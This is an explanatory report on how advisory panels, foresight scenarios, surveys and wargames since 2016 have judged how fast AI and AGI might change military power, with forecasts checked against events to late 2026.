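# Workshops, surveys and wargames on how fast AI will change military power

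## What these exercises ask and how they differ

Since 2023, think tanks, governments and forecasting groups have asked national security practitioners and AI researchers how soon very capable AI might arrive and how it would change the balance of military power. These exercises include meetings, questionnaires, games, and websites where anyone can post a probability. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at human level or better. Some also cover artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed humans in most or all of that work. Organisers define AGI differently, so dates from different exercises are often not comparable.

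### Gradual change or a sudden shift

Many defense analysts expect AI to change war gradually, at the pace armed forces buy equipment, train people to use it and rewrite their doctrine (official guidance on how to fight), while many researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect a sudden shift if AGI arrives.

The gradual view relies on how slowly armed forces have absorbed earlier changes. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and sorts the obstacles into eight kinds, including cultural inertia, testing requirements and the need for human approval before anyone uses force. In one of his examples, the US Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025. War shortens such delays but doesn't remove them. Washington agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to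 Ukraine, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft with none of the unknowns of a new kind of weapon.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, makes a more general objection in the ChinaTalk interview *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He doubts that AGI will come as a single moment with a jump in capability, or that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He worries that American companies will lead the world in AI while the American government lags in using it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster.

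The argument for a sudden shift starts with AI companies automating their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster still. This "intelligence explosion" would compress years of advances into months or less. Whether the loop speeds up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, each improvement adds too little research capacity to offset the growing difficulty of the next one, and progress fades. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and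 a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

A state in the middle of such an explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the idea, wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He is describing what is usually called first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for the state that reaches AGI first. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the evidence on *r* is thin, that a shortage of computing power for experiments might stall the loop, and that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains still take time.

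*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that ASI would give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival only if it undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. It adds that if AI spread through economies the way industrial technology did, other states could probably keep rough parity.

Views within each of the two camps vary, so a participant's profession is weak evidence of how fast they expect AI to change military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write about catastrophic risk from AI, yet they doubt that AGI would soon confer a decisive advantage, because military strength depends largely on having many drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, writes for military readers at Marine Corps University Press and expects "an immediate and total disruption"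 of strategic thought. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take superintelligence seriously but note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War and Germany surpassed it in the Second by adopting tanks systematically.

### Capability pace and fielding pace

Part of this disagreement disappears once we distinguish capability pace, which is how fast AI systems improve, from fielding pace, which is how fast armed forces turn available AI into working military strength. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it measurably affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist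 who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

Suppose two analysts agree that AGI will exist in 2030. One thinks armed forces will need two years to make real use of it, and so expects the military effect in 2032. The other thinks they will need twelve years, as long as the Army spent on its fitness test, and expects it in 2042. A survey that asked only when AGI will arrive would record the same answer from both. A survey that asked only about the date of military effect could also hide disagreement. An analyst who expects AGI in 2028 and a twelve-year delay would answer 2040, and so would one who expects AGI in 2038 and a two-year delay.

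Adding the two numbers assumes that the delay stays the same however capable the AI becomes, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption. Sarma and colleagues describe a "rapid diffusion" position, on which highly capable systems would adapt themselves to the organisations using them and solve their own deployment problems. On this view, a twelve-year delay comes from human staff work and would shrink once AI did that work. The opposing position is that regulation, organisational change and physical infrastructure will slow adoption whatever the AI can do. The political scientist James Fearon gives an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, someone would still have to build the factories. A military would then have to make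 thousands of further choices, over which people and departments have conflicting preferences, before the swarm became an operational force.

Fearon's case is strong for manufactured goods but weaker for software. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) distinguished two ways AGI could change military power. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defenses that it makes a crippling first cyber strike possible. The other is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. The same person can therefore expect a short delay for the cyber weapon and a long one for a drone fleet. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, would dispute the long delay even for drones, because they expect an "industrial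 explosion" in which physical production grows very fast. They think this could shift power decisively towards whichever countries expand their industry quickest.

### Why organisers rely on judgement

AGI's military effects can't be measured directly because they lie in the future, and current proxies for them are poor. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. The standard tests of AI ability quickly stop being useful because, according to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach near-perfect scores on the leading ones within two years of release. AI companies hold the most informative data, on how much AI speeds up their own research, but mostly keep it private.

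Fielding looks easier to measure because armies keep records, but the numbers measure something narrower than military strength. Steckler reports an official's figures for Maven, the software that helps US forces find and process targets. Computer vision raised Maven's rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. US forces used Maven in the air campaign against Iran, but Steckler judges that faster targeting brought no strategic success there. Counting deliveries has a similar flaw. An article in the defense publication War on the Rocks warns that the Pentagon may be speeding up the fielding of systems that it "cannot yet adopt at scale".

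There is no agreed historical yardstick either. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. An analyst could defend using either precedent. Simulation does not solve the problem. Fearon argues that military forecasts usually concern events for which no real test data can exist, so modellers have to rely on assumptions, and it is then very hard to tell a good model from a misleading one.

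Organisers therefore turn to elicitation, the collection of people's judgements by a set procedure. The practice is well established in fields where officials must act on incomplete science. *We're only in it for the knowledge?*, a paper on environment and health, traces it to the Delphi method, one of the earliest formal techniques for consulting experts. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* calls it "one of the only options" when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence, but acknowledges criticism of its validity. That criticism applies more strongly to AGI than to air pollution, because toxicologists have seen many pollutants and their effects, whereas nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Elicitation can show what informed people believe and where they disagree, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

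### The eight formats

An advisory panel is a small group, usually of senior figures, whom a government or legislature appoints to study a question. Members take evidence over months or years and sign a joint report, so the wording tends towards what all of them can accept. A foresight report, typically by government analysts or a think tank, describes several possible futures and what each would demand. It does not have to identify the most likely one, and often does not.

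A workshop is a meeting of invited experts, which the organisers usually summarise in a report. Many organisers apply the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it or who attended. Readers of the summary generally cannot tell whether a worry came from one person or from most of the participants.

In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials responding to a written crisis while a facilitator guides the discussion. RAND's Day After AGI exercises are of this kind, although Sarma and colleagues call them wargaming, and the field uses the two terms loosely. In a wargame in the strict sense, opposing players make decisions, and rules or referees determine the effects. The organisers, called the control team, run the game, introduce events and decide what the players' moves achieve, such as whether a cyberattack using a new AI system works.

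A survey puts the same questions to many people, who answer separately. The closest to this subject is a 2026 survey of national security practitioners. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for events with deadlines, often debate and revise their forecasts, and are scored by the organisers once the outcomes are known. Some tournaments have subject experts compete against superforecasters, people whose forecasts were unusually accurate in earlier contests. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent therefore scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and the entrant with the lowest total wins.

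Crowd platforms such as Metaculus let large numbers of forecasters answer a question and update their answers whenever they like, then combine the answers into a running estimate. Each question needs criteria for checking the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows what forecasters are predicting, because a platform cannot resolve "AGI" and has to substitute a list of achievements that it can verify.

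| Format | What it produces | Where an assumption or view about pace enters |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | A recommendation | The deadlines the panel sets and the urgency of its wording |
| Foresight report | A range of scenarios | An assumption that varies from scenario to scenario |
| Workshop | A list of concerns | Remarks that the organisers choose to include |
| Tabletop exercise | A decision, with the arguments for it | The written crisis, before anyone speaks |
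| Wargame | A chain of decisions and their effects | The rules and the control team's rulings |
| Survey | Percentages or dates | The answers, if the organisers ask about pace |
| Tournament | Scored forecasts | Probabilities for events with deadlines |
| Crowd platform | A running forecast, scored when the question resolves | The same, within the resolution criteria |

Experts can answer separately or in a group, and each format has a weakness. *Critical Orientation in the Jungle of Currently Available Methods*, a review of ways to trace foodborne disease, notes that experts who answer anonymously and apart stay more independent, but the organisers cannot check that they understood the question. Organisers can easily check this in a workshop, but some experts may feel pressured by others. Both problems also apply to exercises about AGI, a term that two people in the same room may define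 differently without noticing.

### Preparing and predicting

Organisers built most of these exercises to improve preparedness, and estimating pace was at best a secondary aim. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say the key question of RAND's programme is how the US government should respond to the potential emergence of AGI, and they want the country ready for it "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives". Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat even numerical forecasts as aids to building scenarios, arguing that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

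That is sensible planning, but it makes the results hard to use as evidence about speed. Organisers pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and under-prepared for, and a crisis set two years from now often suits that purpose better than one set in twenty. The organiser chooses the date, so a former official who spends an afternoon responding to AGI in 2028 has expressed no opinion about whether AGI will exist by then. The same limit applies to conditional questions, which assume that some other event has happened. Someone who answers "If a rival state had AGI, how soon could its armed forces use it?" gives a view on fielding pace but not on capability pace.

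Recommendations can be just as uninformative, because panels and workshops favor no-regrets actions, steps they think worth taking whichever forecast of AI proves right. A panel might call for more AI expertise in government whether it expects AGI by 2030 or doesn't expect it at all.

Views on pace must therefore often be inferred from indirect signs. A recommendation with a two-year deadline is some evidence that its authors think time is short, although budget cycles and elections also set deadlines. In a game, players who spend their turns on procurement reform are acting as if they had years. Premise rejection, a participant's refusal to accept the assumption on which a question or scenario rests, can be stronger evidence than either, but organisers may not notice it. Someone who thinks the scenario absurd can play along politely, and the organisers will still count that person as a participant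 in their summary.

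## What US advisory panels said about the speed of military AI

American officials were asking outside experts about AI in war, and about AGI in particular, well before the exercises that began in 2023. Three panels reported between 2016 and 2021, long enough ago that their reports can be compared with what followed. The Defense Science Board, a standing committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, wrote the first, *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who carry out studies for government agencies, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress created, published its *Final Report* in March 2021.

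### From a charge to an agreed text

In November 2014 the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board which scientific, engineering and policy problems hindered wider use of autonomy in war. The board used "autonomy" to mean letting software make a decision and act on it within set limits. The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked JASON to explain recent advances in AI to technically trained readers, describe how they might relate to AGI, and advise on what basic research to fund. In the defense authorization act for 2019, one of the yearly laws that set defense policy, Congress gave NSCAI the broader job of guiding policymakers on AI.

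The questions a panel is given limit what its report can show about the pace of AI. JASON's sponsor asked four questions about AGI, all about the state of the science in 2016, and did not ask when AGI might arrive.

The Defense Science Board's study had 57 members and two co-chairs. Eight members were retired senior officers, thirteen worked as private consultants, and others came from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM, Boeing and Lockheed. NSCAI had 15 commissioners, and The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. According to VentureBeat, the commissioners included the chief executive of Oracle, the chief scientist of Microsoft, the head of AI at Google Cloud, and Andrew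 Jassy, who was about to become chief executive of Amazon. JASON did not list its authors.

Panels get most of their evidence from briefings. The Defense Science Board heard 25 speakers between February and July 2015, including Work, who was then in office. JASON heard 17 over three days in the summer of 2016. All of JASON's briefings were unclassified, and nobody briefed it on weapons or software that the Pentagon was developing. Members of the Defense Science Board can receive classified briefings, but a public report must omit secret material, and the Pentagon's security reviewers must clear it. They cleared the board's autonomy study in June 2016, ten months after the board had stopped gathering information. During those ten months, Google's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, a result that JASON called a surprise.

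Some people advised or served on more than one panel. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed both the board and JASON. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory and Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research advised the board's study and then briefed JASON. Robert Work briefed the board and later helped lead NSCAI. Agreement among the three reports is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the panels had had no contact.

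As a last step, panel members agree on a text. At the Defense Science Board, the two co-chairs submitted the finished study to the board's chairman, Craig Fields, who had also served on it. He endorsed every recommendation and sent the study to the under secretary. NSCAI voted in public. A press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) called the vote unanimous, but VentureBeat reported that the commissioners from Google and Microsoft abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

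### What the panels said about AGI

The Defense Science Board treated general intelligence as a long-term problem that did not have to be solved to build valuable military software. It sorted machine abilities into those already available, those likely in the near term and those that might come in the long term. It put natural language processing in the near-term group, and abstraction, inference, judgment and "general purpose, idea-based reasoning" in the long-term group. The board gave no dates for either group.

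When asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, JASON answered "Generally speaking, no." It saw a revolution under way in AI but no sign of one in AGI, and it advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research "modest". It also wrote that most computer scientists thought claims of an existential threat from AI were "at best uninformed".

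JASON concluded that the successes of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, might affect AGI "only modestly". Its reasoning was sensible, but the conclusion was wrong. JASON regarded AGI as a small research field separate from deep learning, and supported this with the history of games. In 1997 a newspaper had predicted that a computer able to beat a human champion at Go would be a sign of something close to real intelligence. AlphaGo later beat a champion by combining neural networks with a huge search through possible moves, but it could only play Go.

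JASON was right about Go but wrong about language. Companies later trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting models could do many tasks that nobody had trained them for individually. By late 2026 the leading systems, all based on deep learning, could hold a conversation, write and test software, and produce original mathematics. People still disagree about whether such systems count as AGI, but deep learning has brought machines much closer to it than JASON expected.

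JASON noted that no machine in 2016 could look at a photograph of a street musician and discuss whether a passer-by was going to leave a tip. It added that deep learning might one day be able to, given a large enough set of data on human behaviour. This caveat turned out to be a better guide than the formal findings, but it played no part in the recommendations.

NSCAI wrote after the first large language models had appeared. It warned that forecasting AI is difficult, and observed that five years earlier, in 2016, when JASON was hearing its briefers, few people would have predicted programs whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose. NSCAI saw no slowdown ahead, but it did not expect a single decisive invention either. It wrote in its executive summary that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough, like a bat-wing stealth bomber", and that competition over it was unlike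 the race to the moon.

### Forecasts and deadlines, checked against 2026

Few statements in the three reports are precise enough to check.

| Panel | Statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Cars that drive themselves in limited conditions may be on the road in large numbers by 2017 | Missed |
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | Companies are advancing autonomy much faster than the Pentagon is | Held up |
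| JASON, 2017 | Deep learning may affect AGI only modestly | Overtaken |
| JASON, 2017 | Deep learning is weak on reliability and hard to verify | Held up |
| JASON, 2017 | Only large organisations will be able to do much of the leading research | Held up |
| GovCIO Media, quoting NSCAI's chairs, 2021 | The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must be "AI-ready" by 2025 | Only partly met |

A consulting firm made the forecast about cars, and the board repeated it as an example of how fast civilian markets were moving. In January 2017 JASON described fully self-driving cars as prototypes. Features that steer or brake under a driver's supervision were already common, so the forecast was correct only if one very generously counts those features.

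JASON's doubts about reliability still hold nine years later. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which suggests that engineers have not yet settled the matter.

NSCAI's deadline is harder to judge, because "AI-ready" has no agreed test. In GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*, Schmidt and Work say that leaders need to build the technical infrastructure and connect experiments with AI to new ways of operating. The Pentagon did some of this. US forces used the Maven targeting software, with a language model added, in the air campaign against Iran (see the previous section). But in May 2026 the department's chief technology officer was still describing a move away from "a fragmented and siloed innovation ecosystem" in his testimony,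 *On Science and Technology Posture* (Michael 2026). His description is only modest evidence, because new managers tend to be hard on what they inherit, but it fits with Steckler's list of eight obstacles from the same year.

Some of the most ambitious proposals cannot be scored because they had no deadline. The Defense Science Board found that as many as 50 people took 12 hours to prepare the master plan for a day of air attacks. It wanted software that could help planners produce a new plan within one hour of identifying the targets. It proposed spending $25 million a year, with a test every 18 to 24 months, until the software succeeded.

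As a group, the panels underestimated how fast AI would improve and overestimated how fast it would be used. JASON underestimated where deep learning would lead, the Defense Science Board repeated a forecast about cars that was years too early, and NSCAI set a deadline that the Pentagon only partly met. These are only a few cases, and a deadline isn't a forecast, since a commission may choose an early one to create urgency. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the pace of AI capability and the pace of fielding are separate questions. The panels' observations about the gap between the two have held up best. The Defense Science Board thought that fixing how the Pentagon tests, buys and manages autonomous systems was far more important, and more urgent, than any single weapons programme.

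### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, took a very different position in November 2024, when the top recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The recommendation included no estimate of when anyone might reach AGI.

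The commission mainly proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading private AI companies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

The commission based its case on competition with China and on first-mover advantage. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power. The Decoder quotes the commission as writing that the United States and China were "neck and neck", with the leader varying by critical technology.

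There are two gaps in this argument. China could be level across a range of technologies without racing towards AGI or being close to it. And the historical claim covers countries that exploited a technology first, which need not be the ones that invented it. Britain introduced the tank, for example, but Germany later used it better. To justify a race, the commission needed to show that whoever reached AGI first would also put it to military use first and then keep the lead. Three years earlier, NSCAI had given Congress reasons to doubt this when it rejected the stealth bomber and the moon race as models.

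The recommendation still mattered politically. Axios (2025) called the commission's annual report a roadmap for Congress and noted broad support in both parties for outcompeting China. On the question of pace, however, the recommendation shows only that the commissioners thought AGI was near enough, or valuable enough, to justify a very large programme.

### What consensus gains and what it hides

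When dozens of panel members have to sign a report, they correct one another's mistakes and strike out claims that only one of them believes. Panels also tend to produce advice that officials can act on. The Defense Science Board made 26 recommendations and named the office that should carry out each one, often with a price. For instance, it proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spend four years and about $75 million on a system to identify the causes of emerging social movements. Congress also finds it hard to dismiss a report as one faction's opinion when executives of Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon agree with former defense officials, although those companies stood to gain from the extra AI spending that NSCAI recommended.

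The board said that autonomy had reached a "tipping point", and conceded that this was difficult to quantify. Its wording doesn't show how many of the 59 people believed the claim. Perhaps all of them did, or perhaps ten did and the others saw no reason to object. This makes the statement much less useful to anyone trying to learn how fast AI will change military power.

JASON's report appears inconsistent about self-driving vehicles. Its summary says that policy now limits them more than technology does. A later chapter says that self-driving cars were only just becoming acceptable in easy conditions, after millions of hours on the road, and that comparable military vehicles would need at least a decade of difficult work. The two passages may come from authors with different views, or from one author thinking about different things. The later chapter proved more accurate. Waymo, Google's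 sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public only in 2020, in Arizona, where the governor had welcomed tests since 2015.

A panel's report can also leave out the dissent of experts who briefed it. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who has long warned that very capable AI could escape human control, briefed JASON on the prospects for general intelligence. The passage in JASON's report that dismisses existential threats gives no sign that he took them seriously. It quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessman Elon Musk as the people who were worried, and neither was an AI researcher.

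A panel's assignment can similarly narrow its attention. The board was asked how to widen the use of autonomy, and it wrote at length about trust and testing. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* points out that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth.

Panels could show more of their members' disagreement and still keep most of the benefits of consensus. Each member could privately write down a date or a probability before drafting began, and the report could print the spread of answers beside the agreed text, though none of the three panels did this.

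### From outside advisers to serving officials

The Defense Science Board no longer exists as a separate body. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to merge with the Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The War Department (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, blamed "indecisive overlapping groups" for delaying results. The new board met for three days in May 2026 in Huntsville, Alabama. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) lists the whole meeting as closed to the public. The Pentagon had ended its contract with another advisory group, JASON, in 2019, but the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons kept it going.

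Advice that the Pentagon has accepted can also lapse. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them.

Congress has assigned the study of AGI to Pentagon officials. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as "top brass". Congress Docket's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* summarises an earlier bill that would have had the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee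 together. Under the final act, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the secretary of defense had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It appears to have published nothing by early December 2026.

The committee's task is closer to forecasting than anything the Pentagon asked of JASON, but Lawfare points out that the act doesn't define AGI. The members will have to choose a definition, and their choice could shift their forecast by years. They can reasonably call AGI distant if they adopt the US-China Commission's standard of beating the best humans at every task. If they define AGI as the ability to automate most office work, their forecast would be much earlier.

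Some in Congress also want a permanent effort. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Serving officials can see the classified programmes that JASON was not told about, and they control the budgets and training that determine how fast AI is fielded. But they are in a poor position to report that their own services are adopting AI too slowly.

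## Government foresight reports on AI and future war

Unlike an advisory panel, which has to agree on one text, foresight analysts can publish several incompatible futures, so they don't have to agree on how fast AI will improve. The US National Intelligence Council, which studies long-range questions for the director of national intelligence, published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition of *Global Strategic Trends* in 2024, and the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026. The NATO Science and Technology Organization published *Science and Technology Macro Trends 2025–2045* in April 2025. Only *AI Scenarios 2030* is about AI alone; the others also cover subjects such as climate and space.

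| Report | Looks ahead to | Contents | Whom the analysts consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends 2040* | 2040 | Four structural forces, five scenarios | A wide range, from American high school students to civil society groups in Africa |
| *Global Strategic Trends* | 2055 | 22 trends, five scenarios | More than 10,000 people and 47 academic institutions |
| NATO *Macro Trends* | 2045 | Six trends, no scenarios | NATO's network of scientists, through surveys, and two workshops in 2024 |
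| *AI Scenarios 2030* | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 | Five scenarios | 13 departments and agencies, 16 named outside experts |

### From a list of trends to a tested policy

Scenario work usually begins with a scan for trends. For *Global Strategic Trends*, a Ministry of Defence team studied nine regions and five "shared spaces", such as the oceans and cyberspace. It produced more than 60 research papers and condensed them into 22 trends. One is that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI.

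The analysts then pick the main uncertainties, the factors that matter a lot and are hard to predict. When the Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023, it chose five: capability, access, safety, level of use and geopolitics. For each one, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, too many to write up. The office checked every outcome against every other and dropped the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, and the office wrote a story for each. For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from the level of use, making six uncertainties, and scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. It still describes five stories, most of them rewritten from the earlier ones.

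Officials can then test a policy against each future. Suppose a defense ministry plans to have an officer approve every strike. In the scenario called Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 and people still oversee most military uses, so the rule works. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but choosing targets often takes seconds instead of hours, and waiting for an officer becomes a disadvantage. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work, and people mostly rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand, so the officer would still approve each strike but check very little. The ministry would learn that its rule needs support, perhaps from training officers to question the software, and that this training is worth starting whichever future arrives.

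### Why there are no probabilities

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the scope of its work. It argues that uncertainty this deep, unlike ordinary risk, can't be resolved by more data or calculation. The UK Ministry of Defence starts from the premise that "predicting the future is impossible".

There are also practical reasons not to assign probabilities to the scenarios. The office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, so the five percentages would not have to add up to 100. The scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, because officials need a neutral background for testing policies. Any probability would therefore describe a world in which the government did nothing about AI.

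Detailed scenarios are also almost always improbable, because all their features must occur together. If a scenario has six independent features, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all six is about 1.6 percent. A minister who saw that number beside Take-Off might ignore the scenario, even though one of its six features, rapid AI progress, had a 50 percent chance.

But officials with limited budgets cannot prepare equally for everything, so when a report gives no probabilities, they supply their own. The Department of Health and Social Care did this when it adapted the AI scenarios for its own planning. It assumed high AI capability as a baseline, kept the three scenarios with more capable systems and dropped the two slow ones. This was in effect a forecast of how fast AI would improve, though nobody had to state or defend a number.

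Forecasts also appear in the parts of a report that hold in every scenario. The office says without qualification that AI capabilities will continue to increase, and even its lowest capability score for 2030 describes systems substantially better than those of 2026. These shared claims reveal more about the pace the analysts expect than the differences between the scenarios do.

### What the reports assume about AI and armed forces

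In the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*, technology is one of four structural forces, alongside demographics, the environment and economics. The council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* describes such forces as "somewhat knowable or forecastable". The report's five scenarios are called Renaissance of Democracies, A World Adrift, Competitive Coexistence, Separate Silos, and Tragedy and Mobilization. As their names suggest, they differ mainly in how states behave. All of them involve some form of competition between the United States and China, as Bertuca (2021) noted in *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts*. The council expected states to combine AI with better sensors and hypersonic missiles to make faster and more accurate weapons, mostly for the most advanced armed forces.

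The UK Ministry of Defence expects AI to affect almost every area of life by 2055, but thinks the speed of invention may matter less than how people and states adapt. It also expects mass and conventional means of projecting power to remain important. This forecast is close to the view that military change will be gradual, in this case over three decades.

NATO's scientists write that if anyone develops AGI, its effects on research will be "even more revolutionary" than those of generative AI. They give no date for AGI, although the same chapter reports experts' suggestion that reliable quantum computing will be available by 2029. They are more specific about current military uses, such as a US Army phone app that identifies equipment in combat areas, and they expect AI to improve command and control. The main obstacle they see to fielding AI is that NATO's 32 militaries have to be able to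 fight together but adopt technology by different methods and on different timetables.

*A Critical View Of NATO's Science And Technology Trends 2025–2045* criticizes the NATO report for treating innovation as an outside force that acts on politics. That is a little unfair, since NATO's scientists write repeatedly that geopolitical competition and technology drive each other. The criticism applies better to the report's format, because a list of trends leads readers to ask what each technology will do once it is mature, much more than what will happen if armed forces fail to absorb it.

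Of the four, only the Government Office for Science varies AI capability across its scenarios. Readers can compare its scores for capability and adoption with what it writes about war in each scenario.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Military use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | AI is central to operations, including drone warfare |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | AI has transformed warfare, with people still in the loop |
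| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | AI has transformed operations, within shared limits |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | Many countries rely on foreign AI for defense |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | A small lead could leave a rival defenseless against cyberattack |

Military use is extensive even in Slow Burn, which has the lowest adoption score. This is possible because the adoption score mainly measures use by businesses and the public. The office does not separately score how fast armed forces field AI, and it seems to assume they will do so quickly.

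The table also lacks a future with very capable AI and low adoption. The office acknowledges that laws, habits or restricted access could lead to this, but it generally assumed that better AI would be used more. Horowitz worries about this future, and officials who test a plan against all five scenarios will not come across it.

The middle capability level, which the office describes as a continuation of current trends, looks cautious compared with the data the office cites. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of software tasks that leading models can finish about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. The office also cites a slower rate of one doubling every seven months. Even at the slower rate, models would be finishing month-long tasks by about the middle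 of 2028, while the middle scenarios place this in 2029 or 2030. There are good reasons for caution, since software is easier to check than most work and the office says it did not simply extend any one benchmark. "Continuation" therefore does not mean a direct extrapolation of the METR trend.

### How the axes can keep AGI out

Many foresight teams reduce their uncertainties to two, draw them as crossing axes and treat each corner as a possible future. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a grid like this from the previous edition of its foresight report, published in 2018. One axis runs from powerful states to power spread among companies, cities and other groups. The other runs from cooperation to competition. Competition between powerful states is called "multipolarity", and competition when power is spread out is called "fragmentation".

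The grid can place a future with AGI and a future without it in the same corner. Suppose that an American company builds AGI in 2030 and US forces put it to use within two years. On the grid, this is multipolarity if Washington controls the technology and fragmentation if the company does. A world in which AI stalls in 2027 and the great powers compete with today's weapons is also multipolarity. A planner could therefore test a new warship against all four corners and learn whether it suits a world of rival blocs, without having to consider how it would fare against an enemy with AGI.

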